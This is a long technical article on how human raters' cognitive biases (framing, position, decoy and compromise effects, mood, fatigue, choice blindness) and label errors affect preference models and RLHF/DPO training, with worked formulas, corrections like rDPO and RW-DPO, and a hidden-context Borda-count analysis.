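In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. With the first, 400 people would die, and with the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

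This result has held up better than most. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 36 groups and more than 6,000 people, and found an effect in the same direction but only about half as large as the original.

Researchers still dispute what the framing effect means. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than saving exactly 200. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the effect disappeared. If Mandel is right, the two descriptions meant different things to the people who read them, and choosing differently was reasonable. The same difficulty affects the prompt pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues treated as equivalent. They also ran a small survey using slightly reworded prompts from PRISM and PluriHarms, in which about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to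 material with the same meaning. The researchers say they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment.

Position can influence a choice even when the options are identical. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. The shoppers explained their choices by describing differences in quality that did not exist, and none mentioned position.

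The effect of position is much smaller when the options differ. Kirk and colleagues put their four chatbots in random positions, so each position should have won 25% of the time. The rightmost one won 28.6%, and the others won between 23.2% and 24.1%. Position probably matters most when two answers are nearly equal, since there is less to outweigh it. Randomising the positions stops any one chatbot from benefiting on average, but position still affects individual choices.

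Randomising the layout doesn't remove the effect of question order. In 1948, American interviewers asked whether the United States should let in Communist reporters and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. About 37% of people said yes. When the interviewers first asked whether Communist countries should let in American reporters, the figure was 73%, probably because it seemed unfair to ask for a freedom and then refuse it to the other side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%. The effect was smaller because fewer people now objected to Communist reporters even when asked about them first. Raters also judge answers one after another, so an answer about one political party could influence how they judge a similar answer about its rival.

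### The other options on show

Suppose a shop sells two coffee makers. Model A costs $40 and has a quality score of 5 out of 10, and model B costs $70 and scores 8. Half of the customers buy each. The shop then adds model C, which costs $75 and scores 7. C is dearer and worse than B, so hardly anyone should want it. It does not lose to A in the same way, because it is better than A as well as dearer. In the attraction effect, an option like C makes people more likely to buy B. (All the figures here are invented.)

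| | Before C | After C, if nobody's ranking changes | After C, with an attraction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 49% | 38% |
| Model B | 50% | 49% | 60% |
| Model C | – | 2% | 2% |

The last column breaks a basic rule of choice. Suppose every customer ranks the three models and buys the highest-ranked one on sale. Anyone who buys B when all three are available ranks B above A, and so would also have bought B when only A and B were available. B's share therefore can't rise above 50% when C is added. This holds even if customers disagree with each other or their rankings vary from day to day, as long as adding C doesn't affect the rankings. A rise to 60% means that at least 10 in every 100 customers buy B when C is on sale but would have bought A without it.

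Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported such rises in 1982 for products including cars, beer and restaurants. Adding an inferior option raised the share of people who chose the option it resembled by about 9 percentage points on average. Dozens of later experiments also found the effect, but most described the products with numbers, as in the coffee-maker example.

The attraction effect occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that better option more popular. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin questioned whether it occurs when options aren't described by numbers. Their participants tasted drinks or looked at photographs of hotel rooms, for instance, instead of reading quality scores. The effect usually disappeared, even if a picture replaced only one of the numbers. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn made 91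 attempts to produce the effect, many of them with pictures or ordinary verbal descriptions, and got a reliable effect in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people must notice that one option is worse than another, and must not already have a strong preference, for the effect to occur.

Both sides' evidence suggests that the effect should be weak for chatbot answers, because raters see no quality score next to an answer and often can't easily tell whether one answer is worse than another in every respect. The effect could still arise when raters rank several answers at once, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did, if the set includes a good answer and an obviously damaged version of it. When raters see only two answers, there is no third one to act as a decoy, although they may remember answers from earlier pairs.

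The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the range. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky demonstrated it in 1992 with Minolta cameras. One group split 50–50 between a $170 model and a $240 model. When another group could also choose a $470 model, 57% took the $240 one, 22% took the cheapest and 21% took the most expensive. With only about 100 people in each group, the rise from 50% to 57% could be chance. But the $240 model went from being as popular as the $170 model to being about 2.6 times as popular, which is much less likely to be chance. Holger Müller and colleagues found in 2012 that the effect also occurs when people pay real money for what they choose. A rater who sees a short, a medium and a long answer might choose the medium one for a similar reason, and might choose differently if the long answer were missing.

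In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. If customers split evenly between tea and coffee, adding a second, nearly identical coffee might give 50% tea and 25% for each coffee. Neither original drink's share has risen, so this example doesn't break the rule broken in the coffee maker example. But if each drink had a fixed score, as Bradley-Terry assumes, all three scores would be about equal and each drink would get about a third.

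Tversky tested this in 1972 with eight participants, who chose between gambles, between college applicants and between patterns of dots. He found the effect for gambles and applicants but not for dots. Jennifer Trueblood later produced all three effects (attraction, compromise and similarity) in a single type of task, where people decided which of three suspects had probably committed a crime. The suspects again had numerical ratings, this time for the strength of two eyewitnesses' testimony.

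Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, express the three effects with one formula. The score of option j depends on the whole set S of options on show:

$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_{k} v_j(k) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(k,l) + \dots$$

Here $v_j$ is option j's own value, $v_j(k)$ is the change when option k is also present, and $v_j(k,l)$ is the further change when k and l are both present. The probability that people choose option j is proportional to $e^{u_j(S)}$. For the coffee makers, choice shares of 60% and 38% correspond to a score gap of about 0.46. If C leaves A's score unchanged, this gap is $v_B(C)$, the boost that C gives to B. For the coffees, the corresponding term is about −0.69 for each. The compromise effect is a positive $v_j(k,l)$ for an option j that lies between k and l. The Bradley-Terry model includes only the $v_j$ term.

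These extra terms can reverse the order of two options as well as shift their shares. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) gives a toy example in which *a* scores 1.1 and *b* scores 0.8 when the third option is *c*. If *d* replaces *c*, the scores become 0.7 and 0.9, so *b* now beats *a*, which could not happen if each option had a fixed score.

### Mood and tiredness

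In 2004, Jennifer Lerner, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein showed people film clips that were disgusting, sad or neutral. They then gave some participants a set of highlighter pens and asked them to name a selling price. The rest saw the set and chose between it and various sums of money, which showed how much they valued it. Disgust lowered both the selling price and the value to people who did not own the pens. Sadness also lowered the selling price, but it raised the value to non-owners. The researchers explained that disgust makes people want to get rid of things and avoid taking on new ones, while sadness makes them want a change.

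The evidence since then has been mixed. Cynthia Cryder, Lerner and two colleagues reported in 2008 that sad participants offered almost four times as much for a water bottle as those in a neutral mood, but the experiment had only 33 people. A related claim is that disgust with an unrelated cause, such as a bad smell, makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. If true, this would matter for raters who judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies in 2015 and found a small average effect, which disappeared after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

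In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suggested that people often answer a hard question by checking how they feel, without noticing that the feeling has another cause. Their interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer mentioned the weather first, presumably because people then knew where their mood came from.

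Only 84 people took part in the original study, and much larger datasets give little support to its result. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the local weather and found no reliable link between weather and life satisfaction. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine experiments on mood and life satisfaction, in which the effects were mostly small and inconsistent. Mood may still influence judgements, but probably less than the original study suggested.

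Even if mood does affect raters, the effect would matter less for comparisons than for ratings. A good mood that raises every score, like a habit of scoring generously, does not affect the choice between two answers. Mood would affect that choice only by changing what the rater wants. A sad person might, for example, prefer a comforting answer to a more informative one.

The most famous claim that tiredness affects decisions comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They looked at 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that as the judges grew mentally tired, they defaulted to refusal, the easier decision.

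Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they lost more often. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed to another cause that does not require tired judges. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. A judge who does not want to begin a long case just before lunch will hear a short one instead, and the short ones are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the decline.

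The broader theory behind the tired-judge explanation, that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, has also been challenged. In a test published in 2016, with 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, Martin Hagger and colleagues found that a demanding first task had almost no effect on self-control in a second one.

None of these experiments involved people labelling AI outputs, so their effect sizes should not be applied to preference data. Kirk and colleagues say they told the chatbots in PRISM to keep their answers under 50 words, partly to reduce tiredness, but we can't tell from this precaution how much tiredness would have changed the ratings. There is weak evidence from the annotator who found the same rhetorical device annoying almost twice as often on one day as on another. The share marked annoying stayed flat within each batch, which fits a change of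 mood or standard between days better than growing fatigue.

Glöckner's criticism also applies to labelling records. If raters can put off long or difficult pairs, labels from the end of a shift will differ from earlier ones even if nobody is tired. Only a random order of pairs would separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of raters choosing what to label first.

### Swapped choices that went unnoticed

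People may be poor at keeping track of their own choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Wu reports that participants spotted only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and that many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect called choice blindness.

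Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. For four of those pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people never reported one.

One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title, the "morning star", with the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

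The 91% overstates how many swaps people missed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer on the page was not the one they had selected. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Some other justifications matched the original choice, as if the participant had remembered it and ignored the page. The pairs also varied in how much the two texts differed, and Wu required a difference of only about a tenth, so some swaps may have been hard to see.

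The experiment does not measure how often labels are wrong. Each participant clicked on an answer before the swap appeared, and in ordinary labelling that click would have become the label. A participant who always clicked on the answer they truly preferred might still trust a page that misreported their choice, and one who clicked at random would probably miss the swap too. A 91% failure to object is therefore compatible with almost any error rate.

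The result is evidence against using written reasons to check labels. Read alone, the Lucifer justification looks like a sensible sentence from an attentive rater. Asking raters to confirm their choices on a later page is also an unreliable check, since most of Wu's participants accepted a choice they hadn't made. Wu also cites experiments in which a secret swap influenced people's later choices between the same faces, so an interface error that shows raters the wrong answer could affect more than one label.

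### Preferences that lasted two years

When PRISM began in 2023, its participants each wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants their own statements and asked whether they still agreed. Ninety-two per cent did, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. The researchers also grouped the specific wishes in the statements, and only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

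This conflicts with the idea that people have no views about AI until somebody asks, but the 92% probably exaggerates how stable those views are. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants came back, and they may have been unusually committed. They also saw their old statement before saying whether they agreed with it, and Wu's participants readily defended text that a page attributed to them. Asking people to write a new statement first would have been a harder test.

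The edits also suggest some change. Nearly half of the participants (46.8%) edited their statement, so at least 39% of all participants both endorsed it and rewrote part of it. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small. The average edit was 121 characters, about the length of a sentence.

The statements also express general wishes, which don't settle how to label every answer. A person can want accurate, unbiased answers for years and still be unsure whether a neutral reply about Kanye West is balanced or evasive. The rater has to decide while looking at the answer, and its wording, its position and the other options can influence that decision.

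## What do mistaken labels do to a preference model?

The easiest errors to analyse are accidents. Suppose that a share p of raters would choose answer A over answer B if nobody slipped, and that each rater clicks on the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the pair. A label for A then comes either from a rater who meant A and clicked correctly or from one who meant B and slipped. The share of labels for A is

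$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The second form shows that accidents multiply A's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. When e is below 50%, this factor is positive, so the more popular answer keeps its majority but with a smaller lead. At 50%, each answer is equally likely to be labeled the better one, and above 50%, the majority switches to the other answer.

If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and 20% of labels are mistaken (e = 0.2), the share of labels for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With error-free labels, a Bradley-Terry model would put A ahead by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With these labels, the gap is log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05.

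| Flip rate e | Share of labels for A, if p = 0.9 | Score gap | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 4 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |

Large gaps shrink the most. With e at 20%, no answer can get more than 80% of the labels, so no gap can exceed 1.39, however obvious the better answer is. A gap of 4.6 shrinks to 1.35, while a gap of 0.41 shrinks to 0.24. Christiano and colleagues' correction for careless raters uses the same formula with e at 5%, because it assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time and that half of those answers are wrong.

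This uneven shrinking also means the gaps between scores no longer add up. If A is ahead of B by 2 and B is ahead of C by 2, A should be ahead of C by 4. With e at 20%, the labels imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No set of scores for A, B and C can produce all three gaps, so the fitted model can only approximate them.

Smaller gaps do no harm if a developer only picks the highest-scoring answer. They matter when the developer trains a policy, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, the weight of the KL penalty. If β is 1 and the reference copy gives two answers equally often, a gap of 2.2 produces odds of 9 to 1 for the better answer, while a gap of 1.05 produces odds of less than 3 to 1. The developer could compensate by lowering β, but this would not correct for some gaps shrinking by a larger proportion than others.

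### The cost in extra labels

Flips don't change the order of two answers on average, but they increase the number of labels needed to detect it. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A. With 100 labels, the standard error of the observed share is about 5 percentage points, so A's lead over 50% is about two standard errors. If the flip rate e is 25%, the lead falls from 10 points to 5. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so getting back to two standard errors takes 400 labels.

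In general, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². The increase is proportionally larger for lopsided pairs, but those need few labels to begin with. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flips, assuming a simplified policy in which only the weights on fixed features can change.

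*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some experimental support. Its researchers drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels an error-free rater would have given. The mathematical trend they had found with error-free labels still held, though less tightly. They suspect that more comparisons are needed before this noise averages out.

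### Training on swapped labels

Wu trained preference models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 test pairs whose labels had not been swapped.

Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the small model's average margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Halving the large model's margin took 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred answer scored higher, changed much less. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% swapped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level.

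The formula predicts this pattern, in which the gaps shrink but the order mostly stays the same. The exact numbers fit less well. The formula puts the halving point at 25% for small gaps and lower for large ones, but Wu's estimate is 32.6%. The difference may arise because the formula describes a model that fits its data as well as possible, whereas Wu's models were trained on each pair only once. Wu also tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% comes from a fitted curve.

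The ranking can change much more than accuracy does. With 10% of the training labels swapped, the small model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

The test labels contain errors too, which shrink measured differences in accuracy by the same factor of 1 − 2e. If 24.5% of the test labels were wrong, as 63% agreement implied under the earlier assumptions, a measured loss of 0.9 points would correspond to a true loss of about 1.8.

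The training labels had the same problem, so Wu's 0% condition also contained errors. Wu estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong before any were swapped. The total error rate after swapping is a little less than the original error rate plus the swap rate, because swapping a wrong label corrects it. If 15% of the labels are wrong to begin with, swapping 16.3% of them brings the total to about 26%. If 24.5% are wrong to begin with, the same swap rate brings the total to about 33%.

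Wu also checked whether models trained on swapped labels could still pick good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each preference model chose the answer it scored highest among the first N. The preference model trained on unswapped labels served as the judge. Selection by a model trained on unswapped labels raised the judge's score by 0.335, and this gain shrank to about zero when half the labels were swapped. But the judge had learned from the same noisy data as the models it was judging, so if they all favoured long answers, for example, choosing longer answers would raise the judge's score whether or not those answers were better.

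Each model's own top score kept rising as N grew, even for the model trained on coin tosses. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It would happen with random numbers too, since the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of 8, so developers cannot detect bad labels by watching whether the score goes up.

Other studies also found that mistaken labels do little harm to accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly flipping a moderate share of labels barely affected preference models' performance on several datasets, but moved their predicted probabilities towards 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of labels at random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for preference models, from 84.3% to 80.4%. In that study, 100% corruption meant entirely random labels, which are right about half the time, so 25% corruption is probably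 closer to flipping 12% of labels.

### Why trained systems seem more fragile

Gao and colleagues concluded that noise can be very damaging. Because the original labels contained unknown errors, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to define which answer was better. They labeled pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers with it, added errors, and trained a smaller language model on the result with DPO. They then used the same preference model to measure how often the smaller model's outputs beat those from before training.

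When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels flipped, the trained system won more than half of its comparisons.

These results are closer to Wu's than the conclusions suggest. Both studies found mild damage at low flip rates and severe damage near 50%. The formula predicts the same pattern. Going from 10% to 20% errors raises the number of labels needed from 1.6 to 2.8 times the original, while going from 30% to 40% raises it from about 6 to 25 times. Gao and colleagues' most quoted finding, that a 10-point increase in noise can lower win rate by 30 points, applies only at high flip rates, where damage rises steeply. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *When Human Preferences Flip* without that qualification.

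The remaining difference probably comes from what each study measured. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while a win rate over the untrained system also depends on how far the policy has moved, and smaller score gaps move it less. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a stronger KL penalty, which limits that movement further, did not protect against noise and sometimes made the results worse.

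### Errors on close pairs

Accidents are equally likely on every pair, but people presumably make more mistakes when two answers are hard to tell apart. Researchers use the terms "feature-dependent noise" and "instance-dependent flipping" for errors whose probability depends on the pair. The formula still applies, with a different e for each pair.

In principle, errors on close pairs should matter little. Reversing every label on a pair changes the score gap from 0.2 to −0.2 if 55% of raters would choose A, but from 4.6 to −4.6 if 99% would.

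Wu found the opposite. In one condition, Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score margins, and in another the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. In the small model, 40% of test pairs changed order after the small-margin swap and 23% after the large-margin swap.

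Wu's explanation is that close pairs provide most of what a preference model learns from. This is partly right, because the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap has a size of 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. That is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.12 when the recorded choice scores 2 points higher. But swapping the label on the second pair raises the gradient to 0.88 and points it in the wrong direction, so swapped easy pairs should still do more damage than swapped close ones.

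A better explanation may be that the score margin is small because the network has not learned to tell the answers apart, even though one is better. The labels on those pairs would then contain the information it lacks. If the answers had been equally good, their labels would have been close to random, and swapping them would have changed little.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two kinds of closeness separately. They trained simulated robots using a programmed rater that had access to the true reward, and flipped 10% to 40% of its labels. In one version the errors fell on pairs of similar movements, and in another on pairs that the current preference model scored similarly. A third version combined the two. The table shows the average total reward at the end of training with 30% of labels flipped.

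| Where the errors fell | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On similar model scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On a mixture of the two | 368 | 295 | 156 |

Errors on similar scores did more harm than errors on similar movements for all three robots, as the explanation above predicts, but the difference was large only for HalfCheetah. At 40% errors, HalfCheetah earned 270 with errors on similar movements and 2 with errors on similar scores. At the same error rate, Quadruped did slightly better with errors on similar scores. Small differences mean little because each figure averages five runs that varied widely.

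Li and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which can take images as input, to label pairs of images from a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest version of the model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images. The policy trained on its labels scored −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread at random. On a harder football task, the same model mislabelled 46.3% of pairs and the policy learned almost nothing.

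The results in the table come from RIME, an algorithm that finds suspicious labels by comparing them with the preference model's predictions, then discards or reverses them. Li and colleagues compared it with three algorithms that do not look for bad labels. RIME came first in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than that on HalfCheetah but better on the other two.

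In Gao and colleagues' experiments, errors that were more common on close pairs did about as much harm as random errors at the same overall rate, but they were easier to remove. Dropping every pair on which the preference model was less than 80% confident improved the trained system, even though it discarded more than half the data. This filtering did not help against random errors, which are just as common among pairs on which the model is confident. But the confidence scores came from the same preference model that defined the correct labels, and developers have no such model.

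### Errors that follow a pattern

If most labels on some kinds of pair are wrong, the overall flip rate matters less than where the flips fall. For example, if raters get 10% of labels wrong overall but nearly all of the errors are on pairs of very long answers, most labels on those pairs may be wrong, and collecting more labels will not correct this.

Xu and colleagues simulated errors of this kind. They used a formula to calculate each pair's chance of being flipped from features such as the length of its answers, then flipped every pair whose chance exceeded 80%. Plain DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers, fell from 68.2% with no added flips to 55.4% with 30% of pairs flipped and 51.9% with 40% flipped. Wu's small model lost only 4.5 points with 30% of pairs swapped at random, though on different data.

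The effect on what the system wrote was much smaller. With 40% of labels flipped, an LLM judge preferred the DPO-trained model to its untrained version 64.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% with no added flips. Ranking accuracy and win rate therefore can't substitute for each other. A model can lose most of its ability to rank answers and still write ones that a judge prefers, while Gao and colleagues' win rates could suffer even though Wu's accuracy barely moved.

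To correct for flipped labels, Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from its features while training the policy. Their method kept its accuracy at 70.8% with 40% of labels flipped. The test favoured the method because they gave it the answers' lengths, and length was one of the features that had produced the errors, whereas nobody knows in advance which features drive real raters' mistakes.

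### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is the same for every pair and a developer knows it, there is a simple correction. Write $L_{\text{label}}$ for the usual loss on a pair as labelled and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ for the loss with the label reversed. The robust version of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues, called rDPO, minimises

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{label}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}.$$

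Subtracting some of the reversed loss cancels the average effect of the flips. Suppose the flip rate e is 20% and the better answer is ahead by 2. The usual loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is −0.54 for a right label and 2.79 for a wrong one. Four labels in five are right, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or about 0.13, the same as with error-free labels. The same correction works for an ordinary preference model.

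An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two losses instead, as $(1-e)L_{\text{label}} + e\,L_{\text{reversed}}$. This stops the model from becoming too confident in any one label, but in effect it applies the flips a second time. In the example with p = 0.9, the flips have already reduced the score gap from 2.2 to 1.05, and cDPO reduces it further to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using preference labels, 40% of which had been flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. The task was easy. The researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores, and plain DPO also reached 0.99 when the labels had no errors.

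In a harder test, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, some with randomly flipped labels. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true rate of added flips. The table shows how often a separate preference model favoured each system over one trained by plain DPO without added flips. A score of 50% means the two did equally well.

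| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Even with the right flip rate, rDPO recovered only part of the loss, and cDPO was worse than no correction. rDPO's correction works on average over many labels, but it makes the effect of each label more extreme, so a flipped label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under plain DPO. The push also never fades, even when the scores are far apart, so a network that can memorise its labels could keep widening the gaps indefinitely.

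RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' method, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label counts fully, at one half it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. Labels start at 1 and lose weight if the model's scores strongly contradict them. The method also beat plain DPO when there were no added flips (52.8%), so its advantage can't come only from correcting flips the researchers added. It caught about 30% of the flipped labels, but at least half of the labels it flagged were actually correct.

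No method can reliably find flips on close pairs from one label each. Suppose someone knows the true score gap d and has to decide whether a single label was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

where this e is the mathematical constant, not the flip rate. With a gap of 5, that is under 1%. With a gap of 2 it is 12%, and with a gap of 0.5 it is 38%, not much better than tossing a coin.

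*RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that its preference model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. DPO then gave better results than on the original labels. The researchers concluded that reversing had corrected more errors than it introduced, but noted that wrong labels are mixed in with pairs that are hard to judge.

### When the correction fails

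rDPO needs the flip rate, which the labels on a pair do not reveal. A 74% share for A could mean that 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, or that 74% prefer A and nobody made a mistake. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and seeing which works best on data held back from training. If the held-back labels contain the same errors, though, this may not find the right value.

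Overestimating the flip rate is dangerous because the correction can then produce an impossible result. If A gets a share q of the labels and the flip rate is e, the share of raters who prefer A is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and the true flip rate is 10%, so A gets 82% of the labels. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% would calculate that 103% of raters prefer A. No finite score gap matches this, so the corrected loss keeps falling as the scores move apart.

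Correcting for the average error rate, even an accurate one, gives wrong results if the rate varies between pairs. Suppose labels are never flipped on half of the pairs and are flipped 40% of the time on the other half. With p at 0.9, A gets 90% of the labels on the pairs without flips and 58% on the others. Correcting both for the average rate of 20% gives 117% and 63% instead of 90%.

Luo and colleagues tested such a correction in simulations where preferences were a weighted sum of features, so they could measure separately whether a method recovered the overall scale and the relative weights. When errors depended on a feature, rDPO improved the scale, but its relative weights were as far off as plain DPO's. RW-DPO did only slightly better on the weights, and its error was still more than three times that of a model trained on the true labels.

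The correction also treats any minority opinion as a possible mistake. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a long one, and all of them report their real preferences. rDPO raises the majority's share to 83% if the assumed flip rate is 20%, and to 100% if it is 30%. A developer who estimates the flip rate from disagreement between raters may therefore unintentionally train the system to ignore the minority's preferences.

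## What does a preference model learn when choices depend on context?

Random mistakes shrink score gaps but average out as labels accumulate, while an influence that always pushes raters in the same direction remains. Suppose two answers are equally good, but hurried raters take length as a sign of effort and 55% of them choose the longer one. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a 55–45 split could easily be chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.5 points and the same split is ten standard errors from 50–50, so the developer would be almost certain, wrongly, that the longer answer is better.

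A 55–45 split in favor of the longer answer gives a Bradley-Terry reward gap of only 0.20. But if the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the longer answer about seven times as often as the shorter one.

Developers can balance out an influence that isn't tied to the answers, such as position, by placing the answers at random. The model's score gaps between unequal answers then shrink a little, as they do when labels are flipped at random. Random placement can't balance out length, because the longer answer is longer wherever it appears on the screen.

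### Adding up contexts that nobody recorded

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how standard training handles hidden context, which is anything missing from the training data that affects an answer's value. It can be the rater's identity, the date, the instructions the rater followed or a passing mood. Their model assumes that the rater always picks the answer that is more valuable in the current context, so labels on the same pair vary only because the context varies.

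They prove that the trained preference model ranks answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. For an answer a,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where n is the number of answers and p(a,b) is the share of contexts in which raters prefer a to b. A tie counts as half a win, and so does the comparison of a with itself. That self-comparison adds the same amount to every answer, so the average win rate against the other answers gives the same order.

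Suppose raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C in 60% of contexts and in the order B, C, A in the other 40%. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B always beats C, which lifts B's average win rate above A's. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| | In the labels | According to the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
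| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |
| Average win rate of A | 60% | 60% |
| Average win rate of B | 70% | 70% |
| Average win rate of C | 20% | 20% |

The fitted scores mispredict every pair's win rate by about 18 points, but they match all three answers' average win rates. The proof uses this match. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average. With β at 0.1, the policy would write B about 21 times as often as A, although raters prefer A in most contexts.

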